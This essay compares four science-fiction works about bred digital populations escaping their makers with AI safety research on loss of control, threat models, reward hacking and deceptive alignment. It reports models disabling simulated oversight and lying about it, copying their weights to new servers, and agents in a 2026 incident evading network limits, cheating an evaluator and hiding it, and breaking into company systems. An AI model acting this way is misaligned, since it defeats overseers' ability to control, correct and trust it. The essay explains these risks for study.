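# Experimentally bred digital populations that outgrow or escape their creators

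## The shared plot and what losing control means

Science fiction has a small tradition of stories about people who breed a population of minds inside a sealed world and then lose control of them. The plots are much the same. A maker, perhaps a lone inventor or a rich man with a staff, builds an enclosed world where life moves far faster than outside. He stocks it with simple creatures and puts them under pressure (hunger, rivalry, sometimes slaughter) so that the cleverer ones leave more descendants. In time the creatures become useful to him, because they invent things he can't or get through a century of thinking in an afternoon. Then he finds that they no longer need or obey him.

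Four works published over 84 years tell versions of this plot. Theodore Sturgeon published the novelette "Microcosmic God" in the American magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in April 1941. In it, a reclusive biochemist named Kidder breeds the Neoterics, tiny intelligent creatures with very short lives, and harvests their inventions.

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), humans who live on as software copies of themselves move into a simulated universe and let a planet of artificial life evolve there. The planet's insect-like inhabitants, the Lambertians, eventually become intelligent enough to form theories about where their world came from.

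Egan's short story *Crystal Nights*, published in the British magazine *Interzone* in 2008, returns to the theme with a less sympathetic creator. The billionaire Daniel Cliff breeds the crab-like Phites inside a computer of unprecedented speed because he believes that whoever first creates superior minds will rule everyone else.

Charlie Brooker wrote "Plaything", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* that Netflix released on 10 April 2025. In it, games journalist Cameron Walker steals a program full of cute digital creatures called Thronglets from Colin Ritman, the programmer who made them, and spends decades raising them at home.

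Sturgeon's Neoterics are living organisms in a laboratory, while the Lambertians, the Phites and the Thronglets are software. This difference affects how much power a maker has at the start. Kidder can kill his creatures, and at one point kills half of them to assert his authority. Daniel can also freeze time in his creatures' world, rewind their history and restore a species he has deleted, but he still loses them.

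The word "breed" fits some of the four works better than others. It suits Kidder and Daniel, who decide which of their creatures live. The Lambertians evolve over billions of simulated years without anyone choosing which ones survive, and Cameron is more like a devoted pet owner than a breeder.

### Selection and training

Breeding works by selection. Variants that pass some test leave more descendants than those that fail, so whatever helped them pass becomes common. This requires creatures that differ from one another, offspring that resemble their parents, and a way of determining which creatures reproduce. In "Crystal Nights", a man looking at a screen often makes the selection that the environment makes in nature.

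One scene in the story illustrates the procedure. On a high plateau with thin air, a group of blue Phites has captured a pink one, whose kind breathes better there. The blues open the captive's body, study its anatomy while keeping it alive, and then let it go. Daniel is impressed and tells Lucien Crace, who runs the project for him, to select both the blues and the pinks. Ten million other Phites vanish at once, and the few thousand on the plateau are left with the planet to themselves. Nobody programmed the Phites to dissect rivals. Daniel selected for the behaviour after seeing it, and in doing so he also selected whatever other traits the survivors happened to have.

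The companies that build today's AI systems rely mainly on training. An AI model is a long list of numbers used to turn an input into an output. A training program runs the model on a task, scores the result, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that should raise the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training changes one model, whereas selection works on a population that breeds and dies, and people who study AI disagree about how much this difference matters.

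The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent (a program that takes actions rather than only answering questions) to collect a coin in a game. In every training level, the coin was in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Going to that spot had earned the same score during training as going for the coin, so nothing in the training favoured the behaviour the researchers intended.

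The agent with the coin is a mild case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. That agent learned the wrong thing from its examples. Misalignment can also arise because the score itself is a poor measure of what the makers want. In another experiment from the same survey, researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about the systems' answers. The systems got better at convincing those people that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a test or reward in a way its designers did not intend.

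None of this requires malice or much ability. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. It was misaligned in the sense that nobody had meant it to produce such a message, but it had no means of doing either.

### When control is lost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The definition does not apply when an owner loses control of an AI system to a thief, because the thief still controls it. It also does not apply when a system malfunctions and engineers switch it off the next day, because they regained control without great difficulty.

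Other official wordings are looser. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an engineering analysis, compares the previous edition of the survey, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but does not address whether they could regain it.

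"Crystal Nights" shows what hangs on the choice. Midway through the story the Phites improve their own brains and adopt a new language that Daniel's software cannot translate. He can no longer reliably direct creatures he doesn't understand, so by the European wording he is arguably in trouble already. By the stricter definition he isn't, because he can still stop their world, and he keeps it frozen for months while his linguists work. He loses control in the strict sense only when the Phites leave and take their computers with them. The strict sense suits the stories better, since all of them end somewhere past the point where a maker could pull the plug. (Sturgeon's ending is the awkward one. The Neoterics seal off the island because Kidder asks them to, and if he is still alive in there, somebody may still be giving them orders. Everyone outside has lost any say.)

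Loss of control can happen without an AI system turning on anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which uses nearly the same definition, allows for people deliberately releasing highly independent AI systems, and for AI systems slowly gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. Researchers use the term gradual disempowerment for the influence people lose in the slow case, as their institutions come to depend on AI. Bengio's survey similarly distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where people rely on them too heavily. The survey and the four stories all concentrate on the active kind.

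Unlike the definition, the stories treat consciousness as important. Daniel stops killing Phites on the night he reads their conversations about grief, and Cameron commits a murder because he believes the Thronglets are alive. The survey describes the dangerous abilities only by what an AI system outputs and what effects those outputs have, so a system with no inner life could have them.

The survey gives no probability or date for loss of control. It reports that experts disagree widely. Some think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. The survey attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. In February 2026 it concluded that existing systems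 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would make loss of control possible.

Part of that verdict rested on the finding that AI agents still failed at long tasks and lost track of what they were doing. That finding is likely to go out of date quickly. By the survey's own figures, the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a pace at which it more than triples in a year.

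### What a threat model contains

"The AI gets out of control" is too vague to test or to prevent. A threat model explains explicitly how a harm could come about. Here it has four parts: what gives the AI system aims that nobody intended, what abilities let it act on them, what steps it takes in the real world, and what results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat models for loss of control as one of the main gaps in the evidence. A standard case, an AI agent that escapes from its developer, shows what specifying the four parts involves.

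Suppose a company trains an agent to write software and scores it with automatic checks. Sometimes the easiest way to pass a check is to tamper with it. Because tampering earns the score, training reinforces it, and the agent develops a general tendency to use whatever method gets the result and to bypass anything that would interrupt it.

A tendency like this does little harm in a system that can't act on it. To act on it, an agent would have to notice when its developers are testing it, conceal what it is doing, plan over long periods and copy itself to other machines. Researchers have seen some of these abilities in laboratory tests. Models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to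 a new server. But the models that evaluators had tested by early 2026 could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud computer.

How an agent could escape depends on what people have connected it to. A customer-service chatbot has almost no means of escape, but an agent with internet access, a cloud account and permission to run code can copy its weights to outside machines and set up more machines. Limits on access and permissions cost money and slow the work, so competition puts companies under pressure to loosen them.

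Copies of the agent end up running on hardware the company cannot find, or cannot switch off without wrecking something people depend on. This is a loss of control, rather than just a security incident, if engineers can't track down every copy within the week.

Most of this chain occurred in the summer of 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July. They exchanged messages across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors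 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now occurred together in a real system. The fourth part of the chain did not follow, because people stopped the agents. The panel declines to estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is, but it does not accept that stopping these agents proves people could stop a more capable system.

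Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel is too easy on the company because it treats a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about the model. The charge is somewhat harsh, since the panel's press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson before it turns to training. Still, the two sides disagree about whether to blame what a threat model would call the cause or the route. The answer matters a great deal for liability but may matter little for prevention, because breaking the chain at either point would be enough.

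"Crystal Nights" has the same four parts. The Phites want children, which Daniel has made impossible. They think millions of times faster than he does. He connects their world to a bench of real instruments so that they can do physics for him, and they use the bench to leave. The parts take different forms in the other works, and "Plaything" leaves the last one open. Brooker told Netflix Tudum, in *Let's Delve into Black Mirror's Ambiguous Ending to 'Plaything'* (2025), that he wanted viewers to be unsure whether the ending was good or bad.

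| Work | What lived in the sealed world | What the maker wanted | How control ended | Who came to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Microcosmic God" (1941) | Neoterics: tiny, short-lived organisms | Inventions, faster than human science could supply them | The Neoterics put an impenetrable shield over the island at Kidder's request and went on advancing behind it | Neoterics, whom Kidder killed in great numbers; workers on the island, in a banker's attack |
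| *Permutation City* (1994) | Lambertians: insect-like life in a simulated chemistry | An alien world for immortal software people to explore | The Lambertians explained their world without a maker, and the humans' universe came apart | The software people, who lost their home |
| "Crystal Nights" (2008) | Phites: crab-like software creatures | Grateful allies who would make Daniel immortal and win his war | The Phites made a universe of their own and left, taking the computers | Phites, by famine and deletion; Daniel, with burns to 60 per cent of his body |
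| "Plaything" (2025) | Thronglets: digital creatures in the guise of a game | Ritman wanted to create sentient digital life; Cameron, who stole it, wanted it to thrive | Cameron gave the Thronglets access to a state computer, from which they sent a signal to merge with human minds | Thronglets, which a visitor killed for fun; the visitor, whom Cameron strangled; possibly everyone the signal reached |

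## How control is lost in each of the four works

In each story, someone makes a last decision that could have gone the other way, and it usually seems minor at the time. Kidder types a line on a teletype while bombs fall around him, and Daniel tells his staff not to slow a computer down. These decisions are final because of choices made earlier in each plot.

### "Microcosmic God"

Kidder wants to learn things faster than people can discover them. He is a brilliant student who applies other people's discoveries, but he is no inventor. He reasons that new knowledge comes from rare accidents and that he can't speed up anyone's mind, including his own. So he decides to create a race that lives fast enough to have those accidents sooner.

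In Sturgeon's novelette, reprinted in *Microcosmic God and Other Stories* (Moskowitz, 1968), Kidder brings a cloudy fluid to life in a dish and develops it through forms like amoebas and molluscs into the Neoterics, warm-blooded animals three inches long with a thumb on each forepaw. They live for about fifteen days, and a new generation arrives every eight. He puts groups of them into four sealed sections filled with ammonia-heavy air. Then he changes the conditions until most of them die, lets the survivors breed, and moves eggs between the sections to keep the strains varied. Within two hundred days, or about twenty-five generations, the Neoterics have caught up with human knowledge.

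At first he gets inventions out of them by creating problems they have to solve. He subjects them to heavy rain until they build waterproof shelters, then blows the shelters down with cold air. After they rebuild, he chills them, then raises the heat until some of them roast, and they develop a well-insulated wall. He lowers a huge plunger onto one section at four inches a day and leaves the inhabitants little besides aluminium oxide and electric power. They invent an aluminium harder than steel to hold the plunger up.

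This method is roundabout because Kidder has to think of a danger for every invention he wants. It also gives him no control over how the Neoterics use their skills, and he is curious about atomic power. So he starts to rule by fear. A teletype in a glass enclosure in each section prints his orders, and the Neoterics treat it as a shrine. If one of them disobeys even slightly, for example by using engine materials for a building, half the tribe dies immediately. He also shows every fourth generation that ordinary air would poison them, to remind them how helpless they are.

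The killings soon change the Neoterics' own law. One of Kidder's cameras shows a paper that the younger ones are passing around. It puts the machine's commands before everything else and orders the tribe to execute anyone who holds back effort. Kidder had no part in writing it, and he is impressed. As an exception, the paper lets the Neoterics use materials for other purposes when no command appears.

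By this point Kidder has about as much control over his creatures as a maker could have, but none over his banker, Conant. Conant has grown rich on the inventions without learning where they come from, and he now asks for a new source of power. Eleven days later Kidder has a working model that broadcasts energy in tight beams, which took nearly twelve hundred Neoterics most of their lives to produce. Conant arrives with gunmen, takes the model and has a full-sized plant built at the other end of the island. He then hides thousands of small receivers around the United States, each able to draw on the plant and explode, and uses the threat to make the president obey him. No longer needing Kidder or the workers who built the plant, he sends planes to bomb everything on the island except the plant.

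Kidder has overheard the whole scheme on his radio, and he runs to the nearest teletype and types, "Get me a defense. I want an impenetrable shield. Urgent!" Sturgeon remarks that Kidder doesn't really picture what he is ordering. The Neoterics comply by putting a shield around themselves that stops everything, including the signals from his teletype.

For a few minutes, the shield completely protects the Neoterics from their maker, and they receive no orders. Captives in most stories of this kind would be waiting for such a chance, but the Neoterics take the shield down again. They send a message on the tape begging for mercy. They explain that no Neoteric can remember a time without the machine's word, and that they will eagerly await an answer.

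Kidder responds by having the Neoterics raise the shield over the whole island, a decision nobody can reverse. The planes, which run on power from the plant, go dead and fall, and Conant's hidden bombs stop working. Conant dies in an asylum within a week. For years afterwards the navy shells the grey dome without denting it.

Everyone outside loses control because the Neoterics, who never rebel, carry out an instruction correctly, but Kidder is perfectly happy with the result. He and Johansen, the engineer who reached the building with him, make their own food, light and air and continue their research.

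In the closing lines of the text that Moskowitz reprinted, the narrator says that the two men may be alive or dead by now but that it doesn't matter much, adding, "Men die, but races live." The narrator predicts that after countless generations the Neoterics will take down the shield and come out, and says, "When I think of that I feel frightened."

Kidder controls the Neoterics only while he is there to type orders and to kill. Once he dies, the teletype messages will stop for good, and the Neoterics' own law will let them use everything they have as they please. It is unclear whether they would then be a threat. They panic after a few minutes without orders, which doesn't suggest conquerors, and Sturgeon gives no hint of what they would want. They have good reason to resent Kidder, but the story gives them no reason to resent anyone else.

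### *Permutation City*

Egan (1994), in *Permutation City*, puts one artificial world inside another, and the plot turns on which of them is really in charge.

The inner world is the Autoverse, a computer model of a chemistry much simpler than ours. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which one fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. The rule produces thirty-two kinds of atom, which form molecules and living things. The Autoverse has no nuclear forces, and its space doesn't expand. The programmer Maria Deluca is the first person to get a simulated bacterium there to mutate usefully. Paul Durham then pays her 600,000 dollars to design the seed of a living planet. Maria wants the money so that her dying mother can live on as software. She assumes the planet is a thought experiment, since all the computers on Earth couldn't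 run it.

Durham has designed the outer world, a second cellular automaton. Its cells form computers that build copies of themselves, so it grows like a crystal and never runs short of memory. It starts as a cube of a billion processors. Durham loads it with Maria's seed and with Copies, software versions of people made from scans of their brains and bodies. Most of these belong to billionaires who have paid for a place where nobody can ever switch them off. He runs it on rented machines for part of a day, long enough for two minutes to pass inside. Then the money runs out, the program stops, and he deletes everything.

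Durham does this cheerfully because he believes what the novel calls the dust hypothesis, which holds that a conscious life is a pattern of states that no machine needs to compute in order. Its moments could be scattered through space and time like dust, and the person living them would still experience them as continuous because each one fits the one before. If so, a universe with consistent rules only needs to be started. Durham turns out to be right. A Copy of Maria wakes in Permutation City, the grand and mostly empty capital of a universe that its people call Elysium, and learns that seven thousand years have passed.

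No one on Earth can reach the Elysians, because no machine on Earth is running them. They are slow to see that a world running inside Elysium might become independent of it in the same way.

Life on Planet Lambert, grown from Maria's seed, has meanwhile evolved for three billion years and now includes 690 million species. The Lambertians have four legs, five body segments and nervous systems about ten times as complex as a human's. They have no fire, tools or buildings, and they do science by dancing. A swarm acts out a mathematical model in the air, and other swarms adopt it if it looks valid. Once they have danced it long enough, they remember it without dancing it. This way they have worked out most of the Autoverse's physics and chemistry, including the boiling points of elements they have never purified.

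The Elysians watch the Lambertians without intervening. In 3052 they voted to forbid contact until the Lambertians had built computers and created artificial life as sophisticated as the Autoverse, which seemed the safest benchmark available. But the Lambertians can do with a swarm what people do with a computer, so they show no sign of ever meeting it.

They move on to cosmology instead. They theorize that their planets formed from a cloud of gas and dust. No such cloud ever existed in the Autoverse, but the theory is close to the crude simulation that produced the starting conditions. Durham tells a public meeting that they are about to get stuck, because nothing in their world can explain where the cloud came from or why it held that particular mixture of elements. Dominic Repetto, who has been urging contact, wants to lift the ban and tell them.

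Repetto assumes, without saying so, that a question with no answer inside the Autoverse will leave the Lambertians ready for the answer from outside. Durham has a more urgent reason for wanting to talk to them, which is that he can no longer pause their planet. This should be impossible, because every atom of the Autoverse is a piece of data in Elysium's computers. He suspects that the Lambertians' world has become so coherent, and so full of minds making sense of it, that its laws now override those of the universe that is supposed to be computing it. If he is right, the only remedy he can think of is to get the Lambertians to believe in Elysium before they find an explanation of their world that doesn't need it.

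A small party, including Durham and Maria, enters the Lambertians' world to argue that it was created. The Lambertians consider the idea of a creator and reject it, as they would any theory that explained too little. They settle on a set of equations that explains their world without appeal to anything outside it, with thirty-two stable solutions, one for each kind of atom. Elysium then starts to break down, though the Lambertians never attack its people or believe that they exist. Those who can get out launch another universe and flee into it.

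As a piece of engineering this makes no sense, because a program can't overrule the computer that runs it. Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, is frank about that. He describes the "battle" over which world is the primary reality as an "admittedly not very rigorous" attempt to suggest some deeper principle that the Elysians had yet to understand. What bothered him was that the dust hypothesis proves too much. If every pattern with observers in it exists, then observers surrounded by chaos should vastly outnumber observers who live under uniform laws, and yet our own universe is very orderly. Something must favour coherent worlds, he thought, so in the novel he let the more coherent world win. (His later regret about the book has to do with the suffering that evolving such creatures would involve.)

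The same page describes a flaw in Durham's plan. Durham started his automaton in a Garden of Eden, a state that no earlier state could have produced. He reasoned that anyone living in it could trace their history back to that one beginning and rule out every rival version. The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to Egan that, by a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill, an automaton of this kind has Garden of Eden states only if it also has states with more than one possible past. Elysium's official history might therefore have had rivals from the start, regardless of what the Lambertians did.

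The last decision is harder to identify in *Permutation City* than in the other three works. Durham's launch is one candidate, since it put Elysium out of reach of outside help, but the 3052 ban on contact is probably a better one. Before the Lambertians had a theory of their own origins, a visitor could have offered an explanation with no rival. The ban kept visitors away until the Lambertians knew enough cosmology to judge that explanation on its merits. Repetto would answer that earlier Lambertians couldn't have understood it, and he may well be right. In that case, contact could have worked only for a short period, or never.

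### "Crystal Nights"

Daniel plans to stay in charge by selecting for creatures that are happy to be alive and grateful to their creator. He explains this to Julie Dehghani, the researcher he most wants to hire, but she turns the job down. He goes ahead with Lucien and, over the next few years, gives up one means of control after another, usually for a reason he finds compelling.

Selection is the first means of control that Daniel loses. To push the Phites towards language, Lucien blights their main crops and then offers them food that takes planning and cooperation to get, either a plant that needs careful processing or prey that is clever and vicious. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. When some Phites begin to talk and Daniel finds that grief is one of their topics, he orders an end to death. Lucien asks, "How will we control them?" If no Phites die, he and Daniel can't breed the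 population for loyalty.

Daniel has no room for an immortal population that keeps growing, so he reduces births to zero as well. This is partly an incentive, because the Phites can have children again only if they learn the physics of the outside world and design new hardware to live in. The policy works, but it also gives every Phite who misses having children a reason to escape.

Daniel now breeds ideas instead of Phites. His staff spend eighteen months building the Thought Police, a system that runs on its own crystal, the same kind of half-billion-dollar processor that runs the Phites' world, Sapphire. The system helps writing, mathematics and natural science spread, stops laments for the old life from travelling far, and puts mysterious obstacles in the way of any Phite who makes suicide sound romantic.

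The idea they push hardest is that Phites should improve their own brains. The Phites succeed, and the improved ones adopt the dense new language that the translation software can't read, so the system for policing their ideas is not much use. Daniel keeps Sapphire frozen and Lucien hires a dozen more linguists, but after six months they have made no progress. The Phites who invented the improvement had learned by trying thousands of small changes on each other and feeling the effects. They had put very little of what they learned into words, and nobody can recover it from diagrams of their brains.

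Daniel could have left Sapphire frozen, but he restarts it because he has licensed the crystal technology to raise money and his lead over his rivals is shrinking. As a stopgap, Lucien's team encourages a tradition of keeping up the old language, hoping that a quarter of the Phites will refuse the improvement and the rest will keep that group informed. From then on, Daniel knows little about the cleverest Phites' thinking beyond what they choose to tell the others.

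Daniel decides he needs an informant and finds Primo, an improved Phite who has built a computer and has been joking with friends that such a machine might one day hold a whole world. Daniel visits him in a Phite body, proves who he is by starting and stopping the rain, and admits that he ended births. Primo challenges him, asking why he didn't wait until he had a big enough machine, or stop time until he had one. Daniel replies that a war is coming among his own people and he needs strong allies. He asks Primo outright to work for him, and Primo is silent. The scene ends with Daniel telling Primo that he can hardly refuse the one who gave him life.

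Early in his conversation with Daniel, Primo says a few words in the new language. Daniel doesn't understand them and ignores them. Egan leaves open whether they are a joke, an insult or a test. If they are a test, Primo now knows that his god can't follow what the improved Phites say to one another.

Daniel's last step is to install a laboratory, which he calls the Play Pen, in the basement of his tower. It is a vacuum chamber with lasers, detectors, samples of every stable element and a microscope whose fifty thousand tips can push single atoms around. The Phites will operate it from controls he has hidden in a black monolith on their moon. He puts it a few centimetres from the crystals to keep delays short. He also insists that Sapphire run at full speed during the experiments and forbids Lucien to slow it down. This decision matters more than any later one, because once the Phites reach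 the monolith, whole eras of their science pass between Daniel's visits to a screen.

Daniel gets plenty of warning that day and explains all of it away. The Phites build a computer out of single atoms and load it with software that nobody on the staff can identify. Lucien has six atomic physicists investigating, and the Phites have about a thousand times as many. Then the Phites start probing the surroundings of the chamber with faint radiation. Primo reports that they think of this as astronomy, and Daniel wonders about buying them time on a telescope. He doesn't seem to realize that the most interesting objects within range are the crystals the Phites live in. When they begin smashing gold ions together, he feels proud of them.

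The Thought Police are set to block any attempt to send Phites through the data link and to sound an alarm if anyone starts a fusion reaction. The Phites escape another way. Daniel's physicists conclude afterwards that the Phites set off something like the burst of expansion at the birth of our universe, made a small universe of their own and pulled a lump of ordinary matter into it. That matter included the crystal computers they ran on, so they didn't need to copy themselves anywhere. Lucien's warning reaches Daniel in the lift. He hesitates, wondering why nobody had detected a fusion reaction sooner, and the blast catches him there.

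Daniel and the Thought Police software could both have frozen Sapphire at any moment that day. But the software raised no alarm in time, and Daniel could no longer tell when he should step in. This was because he had restarted a world whose language he couldn't read and then let it run too fast to watch.

In hospital, Daniel blames Primo for betraying him. The story leaves open whether that is fair. Primo had said he could barely follow the specialists on the moon, which may have been true or an excuse, and he had never explicitly agreed to the arrangement. No one knows what became of the Phites. Some of the physicists think they could be sleeping safely until the first stars form in their new universe, while others think they may have no source of power and be effectively dead. Lucien resigns to study particle physics and expects that private universes will eventually cost about as much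 as private islands. Daniel, drifting off on painkillers, likes the idea of having one and starts to think about the workers he will need to put in it.

### "Plaything"

Colin Ritman loses control of the Thronglets almost at once, when a visitor steals them. In 1994 he is a star programmer at the games company Tuckersoft. He has created living digital creatures and disguised them as a game to get funding. The player raises a single hatchling until it multiplies into a community called the Throng. Cameron, who is young and shy, comes to the office for a preview and is so taken with the creatures that he steals the software.

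Cameron hardly behaves as if he controls the Thronglets he has stolen. According to Netflix Tudum's plot summary of the episode, he takes hallucinogens to communicate with them and keeps buying better equipment as they demand more power and memory.

Lump, Cameron's friend and drug dealer, then gets access to the program. Thinking it is an ordinary game, he kills scores of Thronglets for fun. Cameron strangles him to protect them, then cuts up the body and dumps it in a suitcase. He devotes the next few decades of his life to the Thronglets. By the end, his flat is full of stacked computers, and he has fitted a plug into the back of his own head to connect himself directly to the Thronglets.

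The episode opens near the end of the story, with a ragged, much older Cameron under arrest for stealing alcohol. He wanted the police to catch him. In the interview room he confesses to the old murder and tells Detective Chief Inspector Kano everything, including the plan to merge people and Thronglets into one peaceful whole. Kano thinks he is joking. Cameron draws a symbol, and the camera in the room scans it like a QR code. Cameron says this gives the Thronglets access to a state computer, from which they can send a signal that will let them join with human minds everywhere, without drugs or surgery.

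The loss of control becomes irreversible when Cameron shows the symbol to the camera. Until then, the Thronglets depend on the equipment in his flat, and he is already in police custody, so anyone who took him seriously could have unplugged it. Removing the camera would have been nearly as effective. But Lump and Kano don't believe the creatures are real, Ritman hasn't been involved for decades, and Cameron, who knows more about them than anyone, is on their side.

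Brooker meant the ending to be ambiguous, and two of his actors gave Netflix Tudum different readings of it. Lewis Gribben, who plays the young Cameron, thinks Cameron has ended human violence by taking away people's freedom. He compares the result to a dictatorship in which everyone listens mindlessly to the Thronglets. Will Poulter, who plays Ritman, enjoys the open ending and thinks the main message is that people should treat others as they would like to be treated.

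These readings don't really conflict. Gribben describes what happens to people, while Poulter draws a moral that fits Lump's cruelty and its consequences. Gribben's reading bears more directly on control. If a signal rewrites everyone's mind without their consent, people have lost the power to decide what becomes of them, even if they are kinder and happier afterwards. This is uncertain because Cameron's word is the main evidence for what the Thronglets want and what the signal is for, and he learned to understand them while taking drugs.

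### Four kinds of loss

Sturgeon's story ends in isolation because one man orders it in a panic, with nobody to check the order. More obedient creatures or a kinder maker would not have changed the outcome.

In *Permutation City*, the Lambertians displace their makers, the Elysians, by developing a rival account of reality. They want nothing from the Elysians and don't displace them on purpose. This is the strangest of the four losses and the hardest to connect with anything that could happen to a real computer, since it depends on a metaphysical idea that Egan himself doesn't take very seriously. But the Elysians also made a more ordinary mistake, assuming for thousands of years that the Lambertians' picture of the world would include them.

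"Crystal Nights" is a case of exit, in which the created minds leave or seal themselves off rather than try to rule anyone. Daniel loses his fortune and much of his skin, but the rest of humanity is no worse off. The Phites have a good opportunity for revenge and don't take it.

"Plaything" appears to end in takeover, with the created minds, called Thronglets, gaining decisive power over people. They also get more human help than the minds in the other three works. For decades they run on whatever hardware one man can afford, and they escape when he goes into a police station on their behalf.

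These categories can overlap. The Neoterics are still on Earth, behind a shield they know how to lower, and the narrator fears the day they do.

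## The view that breeding gives minds ends of their own

Early in Egan's "Crystal Nights", Julie Dehghani tells Daniel that he has no right to inflict the suffering that evolution involves. He defends his plan for happy, grateful creatures by saying, "We can select for those traits." Julie asks if he wants supermen who wag their tails when he scratches them behind the ears, and warns that he might find "a bit of a trade-off there".

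She leaves without explaining. She may mean that whatever makes a mind brilliant also makes it less inclined to be grateful, so breeding for brilliance reduces gratitude. Or she may mean that a breeder who selects brilliant minds doesn't control what else they want. Biologists and AI researchers have developed versions of both ideas.

Daniel promised to select for gratitude but never does. Every Phite he spares survives through some kind of cleverness, such as dissecting a rival, using tools, working out what others know or, finally, talking. The Phites couldn't be grateful to a creator without some idea of one, so he could hardly have tested for gratitude before they had language, and once they have it he stops letting them die.

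The Phites turn out to want children, and Daniel tries to remove that desire. A Phite couple reproduces by pooling spare beads, the small spheres that make up their bodies, and sculpting them into an infant. After Daniel ends births, he changes the Phites' instincts so that they should feel satisfied as soon as they have pooled the beads. Many of them still try to shape the beads, even though these can no longer become an infant. Daniel can rewrite instincts directly, which no animal breeder can do, but the Phites still don't end up with the desires he intended.

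### Passing the test without sharing the aim

Selection and training both evaluate a mind by its behavior. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows when a mind that performs well can itself plan.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for the ones that score best by some standard inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. The person who designed the cap is an optimizer, and so is a training program, which searches for numbers that make an AI model score well. Sometimes the best model it finds may itself search through plans. The programmers wrote the standard that training uses to score the model, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The model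 chooses between plans by a second standard, which they call the mesa-objective, after a Greek word for "below". Nobody wrote this standard, but training kept it because it led to good scores.

Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a point for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things earn the same points. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may skillfully find its way to a red object. The agent that ignored the coin and ran to its old spot is a similar real case. Such an agent keeps its skill in new surroundings but uses it for the wrong end, which is more dangerous than losing the skill as well.

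Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and in doing so it favoured brains that can plan. Yet very few people plan to spread their genes as widely as possible, and some decide to have no children. In a footnote, the researchers say they don't expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, as proof that such a gap can exist. That seems right, because one case can't show how often a search for capable minds produces minds that want something else, and they concede that researchers have a very poor understanding of the conditions under which this happens.

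They discuss the possibility that a model might understand what its trainers are scoring and aim for a good score only as a means to some other end, which they call deceptive alignment. Such a model does as well in training as one that shares the trainers' aim, so the breeder can't tell them apart by their scores. If Daniel had begun deleting ungrateful Phites once they could talk, any Phite that worked out the rule would have had a strong reason to thank him, whether or not it was grateful.

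Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely much more on the human case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title is their forecast for AI that far surpasses people. One chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases their core claim as being that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. Nobody could easily have predicted ice cream, contraception or the artificial sweetener sucralose from human evolution.

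Sucralose illustrates the reasoning. Human ancestors who ate energy-rich food did better, and they passed on a liking for certain tastes, which in their surroundings usually led to energy. Then chemists learned to make the taste without the energy, and people bought it. An observer who knew only that selection rewarded well-fed ancestors would have expected people to seek out food, but probably not to pay for a sweetener that doesn't feed them.

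Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems could kill people without hating them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if such systems cared nothing for people and used the world's resources for their own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect. The two also don't think engineers can check a model's goals by looking inside it. Biologists can't work out an animal's behaviour from its DNA, and according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights produce its behaviour.

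The sucralose story is good evidence that selection produces surprises, but weaker evidence for the forecast. An observer who failed to predict artificial sweeteners could still have predicted that people would enjoy eating, fear heights and look after their babies. Minds produced by selection tend to want things that used to go with passing the test. How badly this turns out depends on how much their surroundings change, and a mind far cleverer than its breeder can change its surroundings a great deal.

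### What competition favours

None of this predicts which unchosen aims a population will end up with, but Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

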